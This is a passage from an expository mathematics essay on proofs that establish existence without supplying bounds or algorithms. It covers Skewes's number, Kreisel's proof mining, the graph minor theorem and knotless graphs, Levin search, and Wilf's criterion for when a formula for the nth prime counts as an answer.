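| Bays and Hudson, 2000 | 1.398 × 10^316 | 1 million |
| Chao and Plymen, 2010 | 1.398 × 10^316 | 2 million |
| Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel, 2015 | e^727.951336105, just under 1.398 × 10^316 | 525 million |

Revers improved the error terms in 2025. This narrowed two of the earlier search ranges by about a third but did not change the record.

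Nobody can yet name a specific x for which π(x) is larger than li(x), as *New bounds for the prime counting function π(x)* (2014) points out. Revers proves that this holds for more than 4.6 × 10^154 whole numbers in a row, but they lie somewhere in an interval more than 10^312 long, so we can't point to any of them. We now have a useful bound on how far to look, but no example.

No one knows the smallest x either. *Prime Number Races* describes the case for a value near 1.3982 × 10^316 as compelling. Revers lists 13 earlier places, the first near 10^42, where the waves come close to cancelling the −1. He thinks it would be very hard to prove that no crossing occurs at any of them.

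### What a proof contains besides its theorem

Littlewood's theorem guarantees that a program comparing π(x) with li(x) for x = 2, 3, 4 and so on will eventually stop, but we don't know when. In papers of 1951 and 1952, Kreisel proposed looking for this kind of missing information in proofs. Kohlenbach (2022) explains in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining* that Kreisel wanted to know "what more we know" when we have derived a theorem by particular means than when we merely know that it's true. He took his tools from David Hilbert's followers, who had developed them to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions.

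One of these tools is Herbrand's theorem. Suppose that pure logic, together with axioms that hold for all objects, proves "there is an x such that A(x)", where A(x) contains no further "for all" or "there is". Then there is a finite list of expressions t₁, ..., t_k for which the same axioms prove "A(t₁) or ... or A(t_k)". Jarden's proof about irrational powers already has this form, if we treat "is irrational" as a basic property, because it narrows the choice to two pairs. It does not determine which pair works, because we have no routine calculation for deciding whether a number is irrational. When we can check A by calculation, we can test each expression on the list and keep one that works.

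In many theorems, a "for all" follows the "there is", so testing is not enough. For example, any sequence of non-negative whole numbers f(0), f(1), f(2), ... has a smallest value, so there is an n such that f(n) ≤ f(m) for all m. But no general method finds n. Let f(k) be 1 as long as Goldbach's conjecture holds up to k, and 0 from the first failure onwards. Finding n for this sequence would settle the conjecture.

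Kreisel's no-counterexample interpretation requires something weaker. Suppose a critic has a rule g and claims that g(n) is a counterexample for every n, because f(g(n)) is smaller than f(n). We only need to find one n for which the critic is wrong. Say f(0) = 3.

1. Try n = 0. If the critic is right, f(g(0)) is at most 2.
2. Try n = g(0). If the critic is right again, f(g(g(0))) is at most 1.
3. Try n = g(g(0)). If the critic is still right, f(g(g(g(0)))) is 0.
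4. Try n = g(g(g(0))). Nothing is smaller than 0, so now the critic must be wrong.

So one of these four values of n works, whatever the rule and the rest of the sequence. In classical logic, the weaker statement, taken for every g, is equivalent to the original, because if there were no smallest value, some rule would always give a smaller one. The weaker statement is still far more useful for computation, because it comes with a list of candidates to try.

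### Convergence without a rate

Kreisel's first example was a sequence that never decreases and never exceeds some fixed number. Every such sequence converges. Normally we'd also like to know the rate of convergence, that is, how far along the sequence we must go before the total remaining rise is less than, say, 1/1000.

In 1949 Ernst Specker showed that a bounded, increasing sequence of computable numbers may have no computable rate of convergence. To build one, number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, ... and let a_n be the sum of 2^(−i) over every program i up to n that halts within n steps. Each a_n is easy to compute, and the sequence stays between 0 and 1. Suppose that for any i we could compute a point N, no smaller than i, after which the sequence rises by less than 2^(−i) in total. If program i halted after step N, it would add 2^(−i), so it must halt by step N or never. We could then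 decide whether any program halts by running it for N steps, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936. So no analysis of the proof that this sequence converges can yield a computable rate.

The no-counterexample interpretation still gives a bound here. Given a tolerance of 1/10 and a function g, the task is to find an n such that the sequence rises by no more than 1/10 between n and n + g(n). If g(n) = n + 1, the stretch runs from n to 2n + 1, and at least one of n = 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255 and 511 must work. These ten stretches overlap only at their endpoints, so a rise of more than 1/10 on each would add up to a rise of more than 1.

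The bound of 511 holds for every non-decreasing sequence between 0 and 1, including Specker's, but we can't tell from it whether the sequence will rise again after the stretch ends. Terence Tao rediscovered this kind of statement in 2007 and called it metastability. *Logical Metatheorems for Abstract Spaces axiomatized in Positive Bounded Logic II* (2026) notes that logicians had computed such bounds before metastability had that name.

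### Did Kreisel find a bound in Littlewood's proof?

By Littlewood's theorem, for every n there is an x above n with π(x) > li(x), and we can check any particular x by calculation. A proof of a statement of this form in ordinary arithmetic always yields a computable bound, even if the proof splits into undecided cases. This doesn't extend to Siegel's constant, because it has to work for infinitely many characters at once.

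How much Kreisel extracted is disputed. He claimed bounds of three or four stacked exponentials. Feferman (1998), in *Kreisel's "unwinding" program*, examined the arguments in detail and judged them "seriously wanting". Urquhart (2006), in *Solovay's question about the Skewes bound*, quotes Feferman's complaint, from a longer article, that Kreisel extracted no explicit bound. Stolzenberg (2006), in *reply to bob solovay*, credits Kreisel with intelligent remarks about how to extract a bound, but says his own student Bill Hruschka did the extraction, in a 1973 doctoral thesis. Hruschka didn't work out a number to compare with Skewes's, and Stolzenberg didn't know whether that would be feasible.

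Kohlenbach thinks the number is irrelevant. Skewes had needed new ideas to get a bound, and Littlewood believed his own proof was essentially ineffective. On this view, Kreisel's contribution was to show by logic that Littlewood was wrong about the proof. That seems fair, but people who want to know where π(x) overtakes li(x) have learned it from Skewes, Lehman and their successors.

### Roth's theorem: how many, but not how large

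Klaus Roth proved in 1955 that if α is an irrational root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then for any ε > 0 only finitely many fractions p/q approximate α closely enough that |α − p/q| < 1/q^(2+ε). His proof gives no limit on how large q can be, but it does contain enough information to limit the number of these fractions.

*On the Quantitative Subspace Theorem* (2010) describes the usual argument, which also works for more general problems. Roth's method derives a contradiction from a chain of m exceptions in which the first is large and each later one is vastly larger than the one before. So the exceptions beyond a certain size fall into at most m − 1 ranges, each running from some unknown Q to Q^Γ, where Γ is a computable constant.

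The exceptions within a range must be spread out, which limits how many can fit. Two different fractions p/q and p′/q′ are at least 1/(qq′) apart. If both are exceptions and q′ is the larger denominator, they are also less than 2/q^(2+ε) apart, because each is within 1/q^(2+ε) of α. Hence q′ is greater than q^(1+ε)/2. For a more general version of Roth's problem, *Explicit bounds for the number of solutions to Roth-type inequalities* (2026) proves that the solutions in each range have at most 1 + log Γ/log(1+ε) possible sizes. With ε = 1/2 and Γ = 1000, the limit is 18.

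Kreisel had suggested using Herbrand's theorem to bound the number of exceptions, and Horst Luckhardt did so in 1989. Kohlenbach credits him with the first such bounds of polynomial size. We normally can't use these bounds to complete a list of exceptions. If the bound is 500 and we have found three, we don't know whether a fourth exists or how far to search for it. The method also needs the spacing argument. Without such an argument, as *On the Quantitative Subspace Theorem* points out, mathematicians sometimes know that there are finitely many solutions but can't even estimate how many.

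### Proof mining

In the late 1980s Ulrich Kohlenbach began applying Kreisel's idea to mathematical analysis, where it is now called proof mining. His main tool, a method of Kurt Gödel's, turns a proof step by step into functions that compute the missing information. The method keeps the structure of the original proof, so the analysis of a lemma can be reused.

One of his early successes concerns the search for fixed points. Let T be a map from a bounded convex set C to itself that never moves two points further apart. Starting from any point x₀ in C, let each x_{n+1} be a weighted average of x_n and T(x_n). In 1976 Shiro Ishikawa proved that, for suitable weights, the distance between x_n and T(x_n) tends to 0. Ishikawa first showed that the distance never increases, so it converges, and then that its limit is 0. Given Specker's example, the first step seems to rule out finding a rate.

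Ishikawa's proof still yields a bound, because his theorem has the same form as Littlewood's. For every tolerance there is an n at which the distance is below it, and the distance stays below it from then on. The rest of the proof needs only the metastable version of the first step, which has a bound. Kohlenbach published the resulting rate in 2001. It depends on the tolerance, the weights and the diameter of C, but not on T, the starting point or anything else about C. Other specialists had written that independence from C was unlikely.

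For constant weights, Kohlenbach's rate is exponential, but an extremely difficult proof from 1996 had already given the best possible rate, which is quadratic. For general weights, his was the only known rate until 2014.

### How much work it takes

For theorems of the right form, then, Kreisel was right that an apparently ineffective proof can contain a bound, but extracting it is hard. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) lists early successes spread over nearly four decades: Littlewood's theorem in 1951, a theorem of Emil Artin's in 1957 and again in 1978, Roth's theorem in 1982 and 1989, and van der Waerden's in 1987. Leading logicians did all of this work, and some of the results still attracted doubts. The bound that Jean-Yves Girard extracted for van der Waerden's theorem grew very fast, and Saharon Shelah soon replaced it with a much better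 one from a new proof.

Proof mining has been far more productive since Kohlenbach took it up. His general theorems show in advance that certain kinds of proof must yield a bound, and logicians are still extending them. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) extends them to probability, with bounds that don't depend on the underlying probability space. But a general theorem guarantees only that the proof contains the information needed for a bound. Kohlenbach writes that to get a good bound, people choose the proof carefully and use everything else they know about the subject.

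As of October 2026, little or no published work seems to combine proof mining with Lean or a language model, even though translating a proof step by step sounds like a job for a computer. Lean projects do prove explicit estimates. For instance, *Secondary explicit estimates*, from the Prime Number Theorem And ... project, includes the statement that li(2) lies between 1.039 and 1.06. There the numbers are part of the statement to be proved, so nothing has to be extracted. The closest recent example is probably Claude's work for Kimura on Landau–Siegel zeros, but the explicit inequalities in OpenAI's proof gave Claude a much better starting point than Littlewood's proof gave Kreisel.

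## Graph minors: algorithms proved to exist that nobody can write down

The graph minor theorem, which Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour finished proving in 2004, implies that fast tests exist for a wide range of graph properties, including some for which nobody can write down a test. In those cases the missing piece is an entire algorithm, rather than a number as in Siegel's and Littlewood's proofs.

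### Forbidden minors

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between some pairs of them, called edges. A graph H is a minor of a graph G if we can turn G into H by deleting vertices and deleting or contracting edges. Contracting an edge merges its two ends into one vertex. The Petersen graph, for example, has an outer ring of five vertices, an inner five-pointed star and five spokes between them. If we contract the spokes, we get K₅, which has five vertices and an edge between every pair.

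A property of graphs is minor-closed if every minor of a graph with the property has it too. Planarity is an example. A graph is planar if we can draw it on a flat sheet with no edges crossing, and erasing or shrinking parts of such a drawing won't create a crossing. In 1937 Klaus Wagner proved that a graph is planar exactly when it has neither K₅ nor K₃,₃ as a minor. (K₃,₃ has two groups of three vertices and an edge from each vertex of one group to each vertex of the other.) These two graphs are called the forbidden minors for planarity. The Petersen graph has K₅ as a minor, so it isn't planar.

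Robertson and Seymour's theorem is that in any infinite collection of graphs, at least one is a minor of another. It follows that every minor-closed property has a finite list of forbidden minors:

1. Take a graph without the property. Keep deleting and contracting for as long as the result still lacks the property. The graph gets smaller each time, so this stops at a graph that lacks the property although all its smaller minors have it. Call any such graph a forbidden minor.
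2. A graph therefore has the property exactly when it contains no forbidden minor.
3. No forbidden minor is a minor of another, because all the smaller minors of a forbidden minor have the property. By the theorem, there can't be infinitely many of them.

The proof takes up more than 500 pages across twenty papers, and it gives no way to find the list.

### From a finite list to a fast test

In 1995 Robertson and Seymour published an algorithm that checks whether a graph with n vertices contains a given graph H as a minor. For each H, it takes at most a constant times n³ steps. We can test for a minor-closed property by checking for each of its forbidden minors in turn. There are finitely many of these, so the whole test also takes at most a constant times n³ steps. Every minor-closed property therefore has a polynomial-time test, meaning one that takes at most a constant times a fixed power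 of n steps.

Korhonen, Pilipczuk and Stamoulis (2024), in *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time*, explain how the running time fell from about n³ steps to almost linear. The 1995 algorithm repeatedly looks for a vertex that it can remove without changing the answer, until the graph is simple enough to handle directly. There can be about n removals, and each search took about n² steps, which gives the n³ total. In 2012 Ken-ichi Kawarabayashi, Yusuke Kobayashi and Bruce Reed cut each search to about n steps, for a total of n². Korhonen and colleagues keep a data structure up to date between removals, so that the average search takes fewer steps than any fixed power of n, for a total of n^(1+o(1)). For a graph with a million vertices, n³ is 10^18 and n² is 10^12, so even the 2012 improvement reduces the number of steps by a factor of a million if we ignore the constants.

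The constants depend on H and are so large that nobody would use these algorithms for planarity, which has much simpler tests. The more basic obstacle is that nobody can run the test for a particular property without knowing its forbidden minors, as Houdaigoui and Kawarabayashi (2026) point out in *An almost quadratic bound for the minimal excluded minors for a surface*. We can describe infinitely many candidate programs, one for every finite list of graphs, and the theorem guarantees that one of them is right.

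### How much of the lists we know

| Property | Forbidden minors found | Complete list? | Polynomial-time test we can write down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits in the plane | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fits in the projective plane | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Has a linkless embedding in space | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Fits on the torus | 17,549 | No | Yes, without using the list |
| Has a knotless embedding in space | 3,028 | No | No |

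The torus is the surface of a doughnut. In the 1990s, *Obstructions to within a few vertices or edges of acyclic* gave about 1,500 as a reasonable estimate of the number of forbidden minors for the torus. Wendy Myrvold and Jennifer Woodcock later collected 17,535. Ulrigg (2026), in *Toroidal Obstructions with No K_5 Minor*, proves that exactly 74 of the torus's forbidden minors have no K₅ minor, and one of these was missing from the collection. Ulrigg's data include thirteen other missing forbidden minors, and the list is probably still incomplete. Anyone can still test whether a graph embeds in the torus, because Bojan Mohar published a linear-time algorithm in 1999 that looks for an embedding directly.

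If we have any correct test for a property, however slow, a limit on the size of the forbidden minors is enough to compute the list. We go through every graph up to that size and keep the ones that lack the property even though all their smaller minors have it. In 1993, Seymour proved a limit for surfaces of 2^(2^k) vertices, where k = (3g + 9)^9 and g is a measure of the surface's complexity. For the torus, g is 2 and k is about 38 billion, while the largest known forbidden minor has 18 vertices. Houdaigoui and Kawarabayashi have now reduced the limit to g^(2+o(1)), which grows only slightly faster than g², but their formula contains an unspecified constant, so as stated it doesn't give a number for the torus. Even a limit of 18 would leave about 1.8 × 10^30 graphs with exactly 18 vertices to go through.

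Michael Fellows and Michael Langston proved in 1989 that, without a limit on size, no general method can get the list from a test. A small example shows why. For a computer program P, a graph with n vertices is "early" if P is still running after n steps. This property is easy to test, and it is minor-closed because a minor never has more vertices than the original graph. If P never halts, every graph is early and the list is empty. If P halts at step t, the list consists of one graph, with t vertices and no edges. A method that could always compute the list could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

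### Knotless graphs

If we place a graph in three-dimensional space with its edges as strings, every cycle becomes a closed loop, which may be knotted. The graph is knotless if it can be placed so that none of its loops is knotted, and intrinsically knotted otherwise. In 1983 John Conway and Cameron Gordon proved that K₇, the graph with seven vertices and all 21 possible edges, is intrinsically knotted.

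Being knotless is a minor-closed property, because every loop in a minor comes from a loop in the original graph. So a polynomial-time test exists. Fellows and Langston (1988), in *Nonconstructive tools for proving polynomial-time decidability*, made this argument when nobody knew any algorithm for the problem, even a very slow one. They described their tools as "guaranteeing only the existence" of polynomial-time algorithms.

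The problem looked hard because a direct search may never end. Wolfgang Haken had shown in 1961 how to decide whether a single loop is knotted, so a program can try one placement of the graph after another and check every loop. If the graph is knotless, the program eventually finds a suitable placement, but otherwise it runs forever. In *Knots and 3-dimensional computational topology*, Lazarus and de Mesmay (2017) prove in a few lines that a fast test exists, then admit that "we actually do not know what it is". They describe finding an explicit polynomial-time algorithm as an open problem.

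Mathematicians knew of only 41 forbidden minors before Miller and Naimi's computer method, described in *An Algorithm for Detecting Intrinsically Knotted Graphs* (2011). The count was 264 in 2017, and *Three thousand obstructions to knotless embedding* (Mattman and Pavelescu, 2026) raises it to 3,028. The list is complete for graphs with up to ten vertices or up to 23 edges. For many of the larger graphs, the argument that all their smaller minors are knotless depends on unproved assumptions, so some may not belong on the list. But the computer method does show that every listed graph is intrinsically knotted, so any graph that contains one of them as a minor is intrinsically knotted too. The list can't settle the question for a graph that contains none of them.

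Mathematicians can write down a fast test for the related problem of linkless embeddings, in which no two separate loops may be linked like the rings of a chain. According to *A Brief Survey on Intrinsically Knotted and Linked Graphs* (2020), Horst Sachs had found seven forbidden minors by the early 1980s. Robertson, Seymour and Robin Thomas later proved that there are no others, so the test only needs to check for those seven.

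### Questions that a one-line program answers

The graph minor theorem took decades of work, but proving only that an algorithm exists can take almost none. For example, there is an algorithm that decides whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. One program prints "true" and another prints "false", and one of the two gives the right answer in a single step. We don't know which one, but we don't need to know that to prove that the algorithm exists.

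The same argument works for any question with a fixed yes-or-no answer. A problem is decidable if some program gives the right answer on every input. A single question has no varying input, so a program that just outputs the answer decides it. Lean's Decidable class is meant to hold an actual decision procedure, but classical choice can supply an instance in much the same way.

A varying input doesn't always help. Given a whole number n, does the decimal expansion of π contain n consecutive 7s? A program that searches the digits will eventually find the run if it exists, and otherwise it will never stop. But there is also a program that always stops with the right answer. If π contains runs of 7s of every length, it is the program that always prints "yes". Otherwise there is a longest run, of length N, and the right program prints "yes" when n is at most N and "no" when n is larger. We can't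 tell which program is right because we don't know whether there is a longest run or, if there is, how long it is.

The graph minor argument has the same structure. If π contains n consecutive 7s, it also contains every shorter run of 7s, so smaller numbers inherit the property, just as minors inherit a minor-closed property from their graphs. For the 7s, the "forbidden" list contains at most one number, N + 1. The list is obviously finite for whole numbers, but proving this for graphs took twenty papers. In both cases, a program needs only finite information to be right on every input, but the proof doesn't supply that information.

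### Winning games without knowing a move

Proofs about games can also show that a player can win without giving the winning moves. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy ever calls for a cell where the first player already has a stone, they can play in any other empty cell, because an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player has a winning strategy.

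An even shorter argument shows that the first player has a winning opening move in Chomp on any bar larger than one square. The players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top left square is poisoned. They take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever eats the poison loses. Suppose the first player takes only the bottom right square. Either that move wins, or the second player has a winning reply. But that reply would have eaten the bottom right square anyway, so the first player could have opened with it, left the same position, and won.

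Neither argument gives a winning opening move. On a square Chomp bar, the first player can win by eating the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or the reverse. No comparable rule for all rectangles is known.

For any particular Chomp board, though, we can write down a program that finds a winning move by working backwards through every possible position. A 4 × 5 board has only 126 positions, counting the empty one, so this takes almost no time. A 100 × 101 board has more than 10^59. Unlike in the knotless case, we have an algorithm here, but it is far too slow for large boards.

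### Programs that we can write down

Fellows and Langston found a way around the missing lists for many minor-closed properties, which they set out in *On Search, Decision, and the Efficiency of Polynomial-Time Algorithms* (1994). Their method uses self-reduction, which means building a solution piece by piece with the help of a yes-or-no test. Suppose we want to know whether deleting at most ten vertices from a graph can make it planar. Trying every set of ten takes about n^10 steps. The property is minor-closed, and so are the versions with nine deletions, eight deletions and so on. The program starts with whatever forbidden minors we know for each version, and then works like this:

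1. If the graph contains a forbidden minor on the ten-deletion list, answer no.
2. Otherwise use the lists to choose vertices to delete. First find a vertex whose removal leaves a graph that passes the nine-deletion test, then one that leaves a graph that passes the eight-deletion test, and so on. If the result is planar, answer yes.
3. If this fails, one of the lists must be incomplete. Go through all graphs in order of size, checking each by brute force, until another forbidden minor turns up. Add it to its list and return to step 1.

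The program is always right, even while its lists are incomplete, because it gives a set of vertices that we can check with every "yes" and a forbidden minor that it has already checked with every "no". Since the full lists are finite, step 3 can happen only a limited number of times, and the total time spent on those searches doesn't depend on the graph we are testing. The rest takes about n^(2+o(1)) steps. The program therefore runs in polynomial time and we can write it down today, although the argument doesn't give a value for the constant.

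This doesn't yet work for knotless graphs, because step 3 requires a reliable way to recognize a forbidden minor. Miller and Naimi's method may recognize every intrinsically knotted graph, but nobody has proved that it does.

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, is even more general. It applies to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two programs. If we run both in parallel and stop when either succeeds, we take at most twice as long as the faster one. Levin's search runs all possible programs in parallel. It gives a program of length l bits a share 2^(−l) of the running time and checks every output until it finds a correct solution.

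*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) shows that if the best program for the problem has length l and takes t steps, including the time to check its answer, then Levin's search needs at most about 2^(l+1) × t steps. The multiplier 2^(l+1) is the same for every input. So if any program can factor numbers in polynomial time, Levin's search already does, and we can write that search down now without knowing anything about factoring.

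The search would be useless in practice. If the best factoring program were 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, the search could take 2 × 10^301 times as long as that program. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, acknowledges that this notion of an optimal algorithm ignores constant factors "completely". Marcus Hutter later designed a search that reduces the factor to just above 1, but it adds a fixed delay that may itself be huge (*The New AI*).

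### Asking for an algorithm more carefully

A limit on running time doesn't exclude the trivial answer about the Riemann hypothesis, since printing "true" takes one step. We have to make the question uniform by asking for one program that handles a whole family of similar questions. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain check, which a computer can run on each whole number, never fails. So we could ask for a program that takes any such check and decides whether it ever fails. Turing's theorem shows that no such program exists, which is far more informative than "yes". Similarly, we could replace π with any number whose digits a given program produces. No algorithm can decide in general whether a 7 ever appears, because the given program could print 0s until some other program halts and then print a 7.

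Requiring uniformity doesn't help with knotless graphs, because the test already has to work for every graph. We need to ask for the program itself, with a proof that it is correct. But Fellows and Langston's program and Levin's search would both meet that condition for the problems they cover, so we also need a running time with every constant filled in, such as "at most 10^6 × n² steps". For Hex or Chomp, we could ask for a program that takes the dimensions of the board and prints a winning first move within a stated number of steps, polynomial in those dimensions. This would exclude both the strategy-stealing argument and exhaustive search. Herbert Wilf proposed a similar running-time test for formulas.

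A formal version of such a question has to leave a blank for the program and include the numerical limit in the condition the program must meet. If the formal statement is only that a program and a constant exist, Lean's kernel will accept a proof from the graph minor theorem, and nobody will have learned how to test a graph for knots.

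## Formulas for the nth prime: when a correct formula is not an answer

Mathematicians have many exact formulas for the nth prime, but the best-known ones don't help to find it. Some are disguised searches through the smaller numbers, and others contain a constant that can be calculated only from primes already known. In 1982 Herbert Wilf proposed a test that compares the work of using a formula with the work of listing the objects it counts. The test works well for prime formulas, but it doesn't account for other things people want from a formula.

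### A search written as a formula

C. P. Willans published this formula for the nth prime in 1964:

p_n = 1 + the sum of ⌊(n/T(i))^(1/n)⌋ for i from 1 to 2^n,

where T(i) = F(1) + F(2) + ... + F(i) and F(j) = ⌊cos²(π × ((j−1)! + 1)/j)⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, π is 3.14159..., and (j−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to j − 1, with 0! = 1. For the second prime, n is 2 and the sum has four terms:

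| i | ((i−1)! + 1)/i | F(i) | T(i) | √(2/T(i)) | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 7/4 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2, so the second prime is 1 + 2 = 3.

The formula relies on Wilson's theorem, which says that a whole number j above 1 is prime exactly when it divides (j−1)! + 1. For example, 5 divides 4! + 1 = 25, but 6 doesn't divide 5! + 1 = 121. If j divides (j−1)! + 1, the cosine is 1 or −1 and F(j) is 1. Otherwise the squared cosine is less than 1 and rounds down to 0. Since F(1) is also 1, T(i) is one more than the number of primes up to i. While i is below the nth prime, T(i) is at most n and the term rounds down to 1. From the nth prime onwards, every term is 0, so the sum counts the whole numbers below the nth prime.

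The formula tests each number for primality and counts the primes, but very inefficiently. For the 100th prime, which is 541, it has 2^100 terms (about 1.3 × 10^30), and all but 540 of them are 0.

Ruiz and Sondow, in *Formulas for π(x) and the nth Prime*, use the same kind of count but save a great deal of work by stopping at 2n log n + 2, which is 923 for the 100th prime. They also replace the factorials with a count of divisors. Computed carefully, their formula takes about (n log n)^(3/2) steps, while the ancient sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out multiples, needs only about n log n. For the millionth prime, the formula is several thousand times slower than the sieve if we ignore constant factors.

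People keep finding new formulas of this kind. *A prime sum involving Bernoulli numbers* (Pain, 2023) gives several and mentions one by Ján Mináč that avoids trigonometric functions. *Three expressions of the n-th prime number* (2026) is a more recent example.

### A constant made from the primes

In 1947 William Mills proved that there is a number A for which ⌊A^(3^n)⌋ is prime for every n from 1 upwards. His formula gives only some of the primes, but it's much shorter than Willans's. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the smallest such A begins 1.3063778838, and the formula gives 2, 11, 1361, 2,521,008,887 and so on. The digits of A come from these primes:

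1. Start with 2. Since A³ has to round down to 2, A lies between the cube roots of 2 and 3, which are about 1.2599 and 1.4422.
2. The first prime after 2³ = 8 is 11. Since A^9 has to round down to 11, A lies between 1.3052 and 1.3180.
3. The first prime after 11³ = 1331 is 1361. Now A lies between 1.30637 and 1.30642.
4. The first prime after 1361³ = 2,521,008,881 is 2,521,008,887, which gives several more digits.

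If we stop after step 3, we can conclude only that the fourth prime lies between 1361³ and 1362³, a range of more than 5.5 million numbers. We need more digits of A to narrow this down, and the only known way to get them is to find the next prime by other means. According to a table in *The calculation of p_n and pi_n* (2020), fewer than ten primes have been calculated with Mills's formula.

The circularity is easier to see with a simpler constant, the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if n is prime and 0 if it isn't. This number is 0.01101010001..., or about 0.4147 in decimal. Its digits encode every prime, and a short formula extracts each digit. But Pak (2018) warns in *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics* that using the constant to compute the nth prime is circular, because we need the primes to write it down.

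### A polynomial for the primes

In 1976 James Jones, Daihachiro Sato, Hideo Wada and Douglas Wiens published a polynomial of degree 25 in 26 variables. When the variables range over the non-negative whole numbers, its positive values are exactly the primes.

The polynomial has the form (k + 2)(1 − M), where M is a sum of 14 squares. Its value is k + 2 if all the squares are zero, and otherwise it is zero or negative because M is at least 1. The squares can all be zero only if (k+1)! = (g+1)(k+2) − 1, where g is another variable. Then k + 2 divides (k+1)! + 1, which is Wilson's test again.

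To get the prime 7 from this polynomial, we set k = 5 and then look for 25 other numbers that make every square zero, so we have to choose the prime first. The polynomial does answer a different question, which came out of work on Hilbert's tenth problem, a problem about whole-number solutions to equations. It shows that addition and multiplication alone are enough to describe the primes. This is surprising because no nonconstant polynomial in one variable takes only prime values.

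### Wilf's criterion

Wilf (1982), in *What is an Answer?*, considers questions that ask how many objects there are in a set S_n. He starts with a formula that answers all of them:

f(n) = the sum of 1 over all the members of S_n.

It is always correct, but Wilf calls it "unacceptable in polite society", because it restates the question and doesn't help anyone calculate f(n). He therefore treats every formula as an algorithm and compares two costs. Count(n) is the work needed to calculate f(n) with the proposed formula. List(n) is the work needed to produce the members of S_n one at a time, by the fastest known method, and count them. He then gives two definitions:

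- A solution is effective if Count(n)/List(n) tends to 0 as n grows.
- A problem is p-solved if Count(n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This applies only when f(n) itself grows faster than every power of n.

Derangements pass both tests. A derangement is a way of rearranging n objects that leaves none in its original place, and the number of derangements is

n! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + ... ± 1/n!).

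For four objects this gives 24 × (1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24) = 9. For 20 objects there are about 9 × 10^17 derangements to list, but the formula has 21 terms.

One formula for π(n), the number of primes up to n, fails the first test. By Wilson's theorem, π(n) is the sum of ⌊((k−1)! + 1)/k⌋ − ⌊(k−1)!/k⌋ for k from 2 to n, because each term is 1 when k is prime and 0 otherwise. Pak describes this as repeated divisibility testing in disguise. Evaluating the formula takes at least n steps, even ignoring the size of the factorials, while a fast sieve can list the primes up to n in about n/log log n steps.

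Number theorists used to say that there was "no formula" for π(n). Wilf could now restate this precisely as the claim that no effective solution existed. Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko read a preprint of his article and found one. Their algorithm takes about n^(1/2+ε) steps, where ε can be as small as we like, and Wilf added a note calling it a true formula. The algorithm also makes the nth prime easier to find, since we can repeatedly halve a range of candidates by calculating π at the midpoint. About 25 values of π are enough to find the millionth prime.

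| What we count | Steps to use the formula | Objects or steps to list | Effective? | p-solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derangements | A power of n | About n!/e objects | Yes | Yes |
| Unlabelled graphs on n vertices | About e^(c√n) | About 2^(n(n−1)/2)/n! objects | Yes | Not by this formula |
| Primes up to n, by Wilson's theorem | At least n | About n/log log n steps | No | Doesn't apply |
| Primes up to n, by Lagarias and Odlyzko | About n^(1/2+ε) | About n/log log n steps | Yes | Doesn't apply |

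When graphs are counted as unlabelled, two that differ only in the names of their vertices count as one. The formula for the number of unlabelled graphs with n vertices adds up one term for each partition of n, which is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. For 20 vertices there are about 6.5 × 10^38 graphs but only 627 partitions. Wilf asked whether a polynomial-time formula exists, and people have since conjectured both that it does and that it doesn't. Pak doubts that such a formula is impossible, because László Babai has since found a much faster way to tell whether two graphs are the same.

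### Closed forms

We could also judge a formula by the operations it uses. People often ask for a "closed form", meaning a formula that uses only familiar operations, but they disagree about which ones count.

In 1999 Timothy Chow proposed that a number has a closed form if we can reach it from 0 in finitely many steps by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentials and logarithms. Complex numbers are allowed, so π and √2 qualify. Nobody has proved whether the solution of x = cos x has a closed form in this sense, although a conjecture of Stephen Schanuel would settle such questions. In 2013 Jonathan Borwein and Richard Crandall compared several definitions and suggested a larger class of numbers that also includes values of hypergeometric series. They noted that nearly everyone accepts π + log 2 as a closed form, but that people disagree even about an example as simple as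 Euler's constant γ.

Definitions like these don't solve the problem with the primes. Every individual prime has a closed form, since 541 is just 1 added to itself repeatedly. If we extend the idea to functions of n and allow factorials, cosines and rounding, Willans's formula passes. A strict list would exclude it, but would exclude good answers too. For example, Wilf gives this rule for the number of partitions p(n), where σ(k) is the sum of the divisors of k:

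n × p(n) = p(n−1)σ(1) + p(n−2)σ(2) + ... + p(0)σ(n).

With n = 4 it gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 7 = 20, so p(4) = 5. This isn't a closed form, because each value depends on all the earlier ones, but it is quick to use. (Problem setters in Lean face a similar choice when they list the constants that an admissible answer may contain.)

### What passes and what fails

Wilf's first definition accepts some formulas that are useless in practice. The formula for unlabelled graphs easily meets the definition, but for 1,000 vertices it has about 2.4 × 10^31 terms. The verdict on a formula also depends on the unit of work, and Wilf allows multiplications, bit operations or function evaluations. If reading a digit of the binary fraction for the primes counted as one evaluation, the fraction would look like an excellent formula. We can prevent this by counting bit operations and including the work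 of calculating the fraction.

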